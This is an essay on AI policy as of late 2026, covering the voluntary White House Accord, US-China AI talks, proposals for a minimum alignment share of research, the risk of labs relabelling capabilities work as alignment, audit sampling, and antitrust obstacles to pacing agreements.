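Rivals hadn't visibly followed by the end of November. Freedom Bunker notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. The legislation was still an outline, and some politicians wanted much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

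### What governments have agreed

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI). Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord is voluntary. Each company agreed to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results.

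The Accord does not limit the pace of capabilities research or the share of effort that can go to it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also has no common auditor or single method of testing, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They could also use those meetings to negotiate conditional commitments, since the main parties would already be present.

The Accord has had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that its new assessments support its commitments under the Accord. But the Accord also gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet. Mowshowitz thought the assessments might well satisfy it, and noticed that OpenAI mentioned the Accord but not Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

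In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report isn't due until early February 2027.

The American government can already slow some releases. Fortune reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went offline for several weeks because of export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. These interventions applied to more than one company, which a voluntary promise can't guarantee. But they only restricted who could use finished models, and both companies could continue their capabilities research.

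So far, state laws mostly require companies to disclose what they do. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one document to comply with this law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. He worries that any company could formally meet a requirement to report risks without changing much, and asks who would decide whether a report is good enough. The same worry would apply to a report on how much effort a company puts into alignment.

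An agreement among American laboratories would also leave out their Chinese rivals. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, with the next round due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The official statements in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe modest plans for the two governments to exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

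On 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the direct US-China channel on AI was still being set up. Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) adds that he hoped the two countries would also share good practice in testing models before deployment, but warned against illusions about their differences. Neither government has promised to slow down or to spend more on alignment. A way to report accidents could still help prepare for such commitments, because each side would learn something about whether the other tells the truth about its models.

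### Setting alignment's share directly

In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

If every laboratory really gave alignment a third of its effort, and that effort were as productive as capabilities research, alignment would advance half as fast as capabilities. It would reach 50 points in the simple model, twice the original level. A laboratory could reach the target by moving researchers from capabilities or by hiring more people for alignment. Moving researchers would also delay the danger by a year, because capabilities would advance by only 16.7 points annually.

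Neither the Accord nor Amodei's five principles includes such a minimum. Anthropic, the one laboratory that has published a recent measurement, put safety work at about 6% of its AI research compute for a week in July 2026. The proposed minimum is a third of spending, which includes salaries as well as compute, but the gap is still very large. OpenAI's 20% pledge came closer to the proposal than anything in the Accord, but nobody outside the company could enforce it.

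"Safety and ethical use" is also much broader than alignment, so a company could count filters for offensive content or tests for bias toward the third.

Public funding can increase the share of AI research devoted to alignment without any laboratory's consent. Governments can pay researchers whose budgets don't depend on a company's next product, and require them to publish so that every laboratory can use the results. This approach also doesn't rely on a company keeping a promise of restraint when its rivals are close behind.

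Governments have adopted this idea, but on a small scale. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside researchers. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure roughly every four and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, since much alignment research needs little compute. But outside researchers who want to study the most capable systems need access to them, which the laboratories control. Public money would achieve more if governments also negotiated access.

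### The problem of relabelling

A required share gives companies a reason to call more of their work alignment. Suppose laboratories have to raise alignment from a fifth of their effort to a third, which means going from 25 to 50 points of alignment work for every 100 points of other work. If they make half of the increase by moving people and half by renaming existing projects, alignment reaches only about 36 points. If they only rename projects, it stays at 25, although every company will report that it gives alignment a third of its effort.

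Pace is easier to check, at least from a distance, because large training runs need data centres full of specialised chips, and an inspector can count the chips or measure their electricity use. But it is hard to tell from outside what the chips are doing. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares this with the test ban treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but not underground. Arms negotiators could later limit missiles because satellites could count them. There is no equivalent way to measure how fast AI is improving itself, and Amodei concedes that companies might get around limits on the resources they use.

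Checking the share is harder still, because even someone inside the laboratory may not be able to classify an experiment by its effects. This difficulty would matter much more if companies could gain by misclassifying their research.

An agreement could, for example, cap the total compute in a training run or set a minimum time between frontier models. Neither rule requires anyone to classify research as alignment or capabilities, so laboratories would have no incentive to relabel their work. But a limit on all research slows alignment along with capabilities, and exempting alignment research would bring back the incentive to relabel. Limiting only very large training runs may be a good compromise, because it probably affects capabilities more than alignment.

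An agreement could also discourage laboratories from relabelling capabilities research as alignment research. For example, it might count work towards the required share only if the laboratory shared the results with its rivals. A company that disguised a valuable training improvement as alignment research would then have to give it to its competitors. Honest alignment teams would lose little, since their work does more good when others use it. But some alignment findings have dangerous spillover, so the agreement would need a confidential alternative, such as letting outside evaluators judge a result without releasing it.

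Evaluators could also check a random sample of projects. Suppose a fifth of what a laboratory calls alignment research is relabelled capabilities research. An evaluator who examines 20 projects has a 99% chance of picking at least one relabelled project. But if the evaluator recognises only one in ten of them, the chance of catching any falls to 33%. Examining 100 projects would raise it to 87%. Picking a relabelled project is therefore easier than recognising it, and an evaluator who can't see a model's architecture may have particular trouble judging work that could improve it.

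The volume of work makes this worse. After the attack on Hugging Face, outside investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, found the agents' output often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. As AI does more of the research, evaluators will need better tools just to follow what a laboratory is working on.

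The most reliable protection may be to give someone else control of the resources. A law could require laboratories to provide some of their compute to independent alignment researchers chosen by a public body, instead of requiring them to spend a third of it on alignment themselves. Those researchers might still drift towards capabilities, but they wouldn't have a product to improve. Laboratories would lose much of their opportunity to relabel capabilities work as alignment, although they could still offer their oldest chips, as OpenAI reportedly did with its own alignment team.

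### Competition law

Even companies that could check one another might be breaking the law by agreeing to slow down. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harms, but according to Lawfare, they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the justification. A court could put a joint pause in this category, since the companies would be deciding together when not to bring products to market. A detailed agreement with clear triggers would be better for safety but would also look more like a conspiracy.

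Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds only partial protection in existing law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for instance, makes courts weigh the benefits of joint research and can reduce the damages participants might have to pay. But it was written for companies that want to develop something together, so it is poorly suited to a promise not to develop something. The firm therefore recommends involving the government and possibly seeking new legislation. Amodei has also asked for an exemption that would let companies agree on limits.

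Courts and regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements to slow down. Laboratories that made one would save money on research and face less pressure to cut prices, even if they did nothing for safety with the extra time. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that pacing would protect established companies such as Anthropic from newcomers who can't afford to comply. A limit set by Congress would remove the need for a private agreement and would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate. But large companies could still influence the rules in their favour, so a legal limit should probably apply only to the most capable models.

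Competition law is likely to be less of an obstacle to alignment research. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) discusses how joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risk, and warns that fear of antitrust action may deter even clearly beneficial projects. But companies that jointly fund alignment research are adding to what they produce, which is much easier to defend than a promise to produce less. Agreeing to a minimum share for alignment research falls between the two, because a company with a fixed budget can only reach that share by doing less capabilities research.

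Laboratories that are waiting for Congress to act could start by putting money and compute into a common alignment programme, each contributing only if the others do. They could verify the contributions without classifying anyone's internal research as alignment or capabilities, and they wouldn't have to agree on when to release a model. The programme would raise alignment's share of research resources only if the companies didn't cut their own alignment teams to pay for it.
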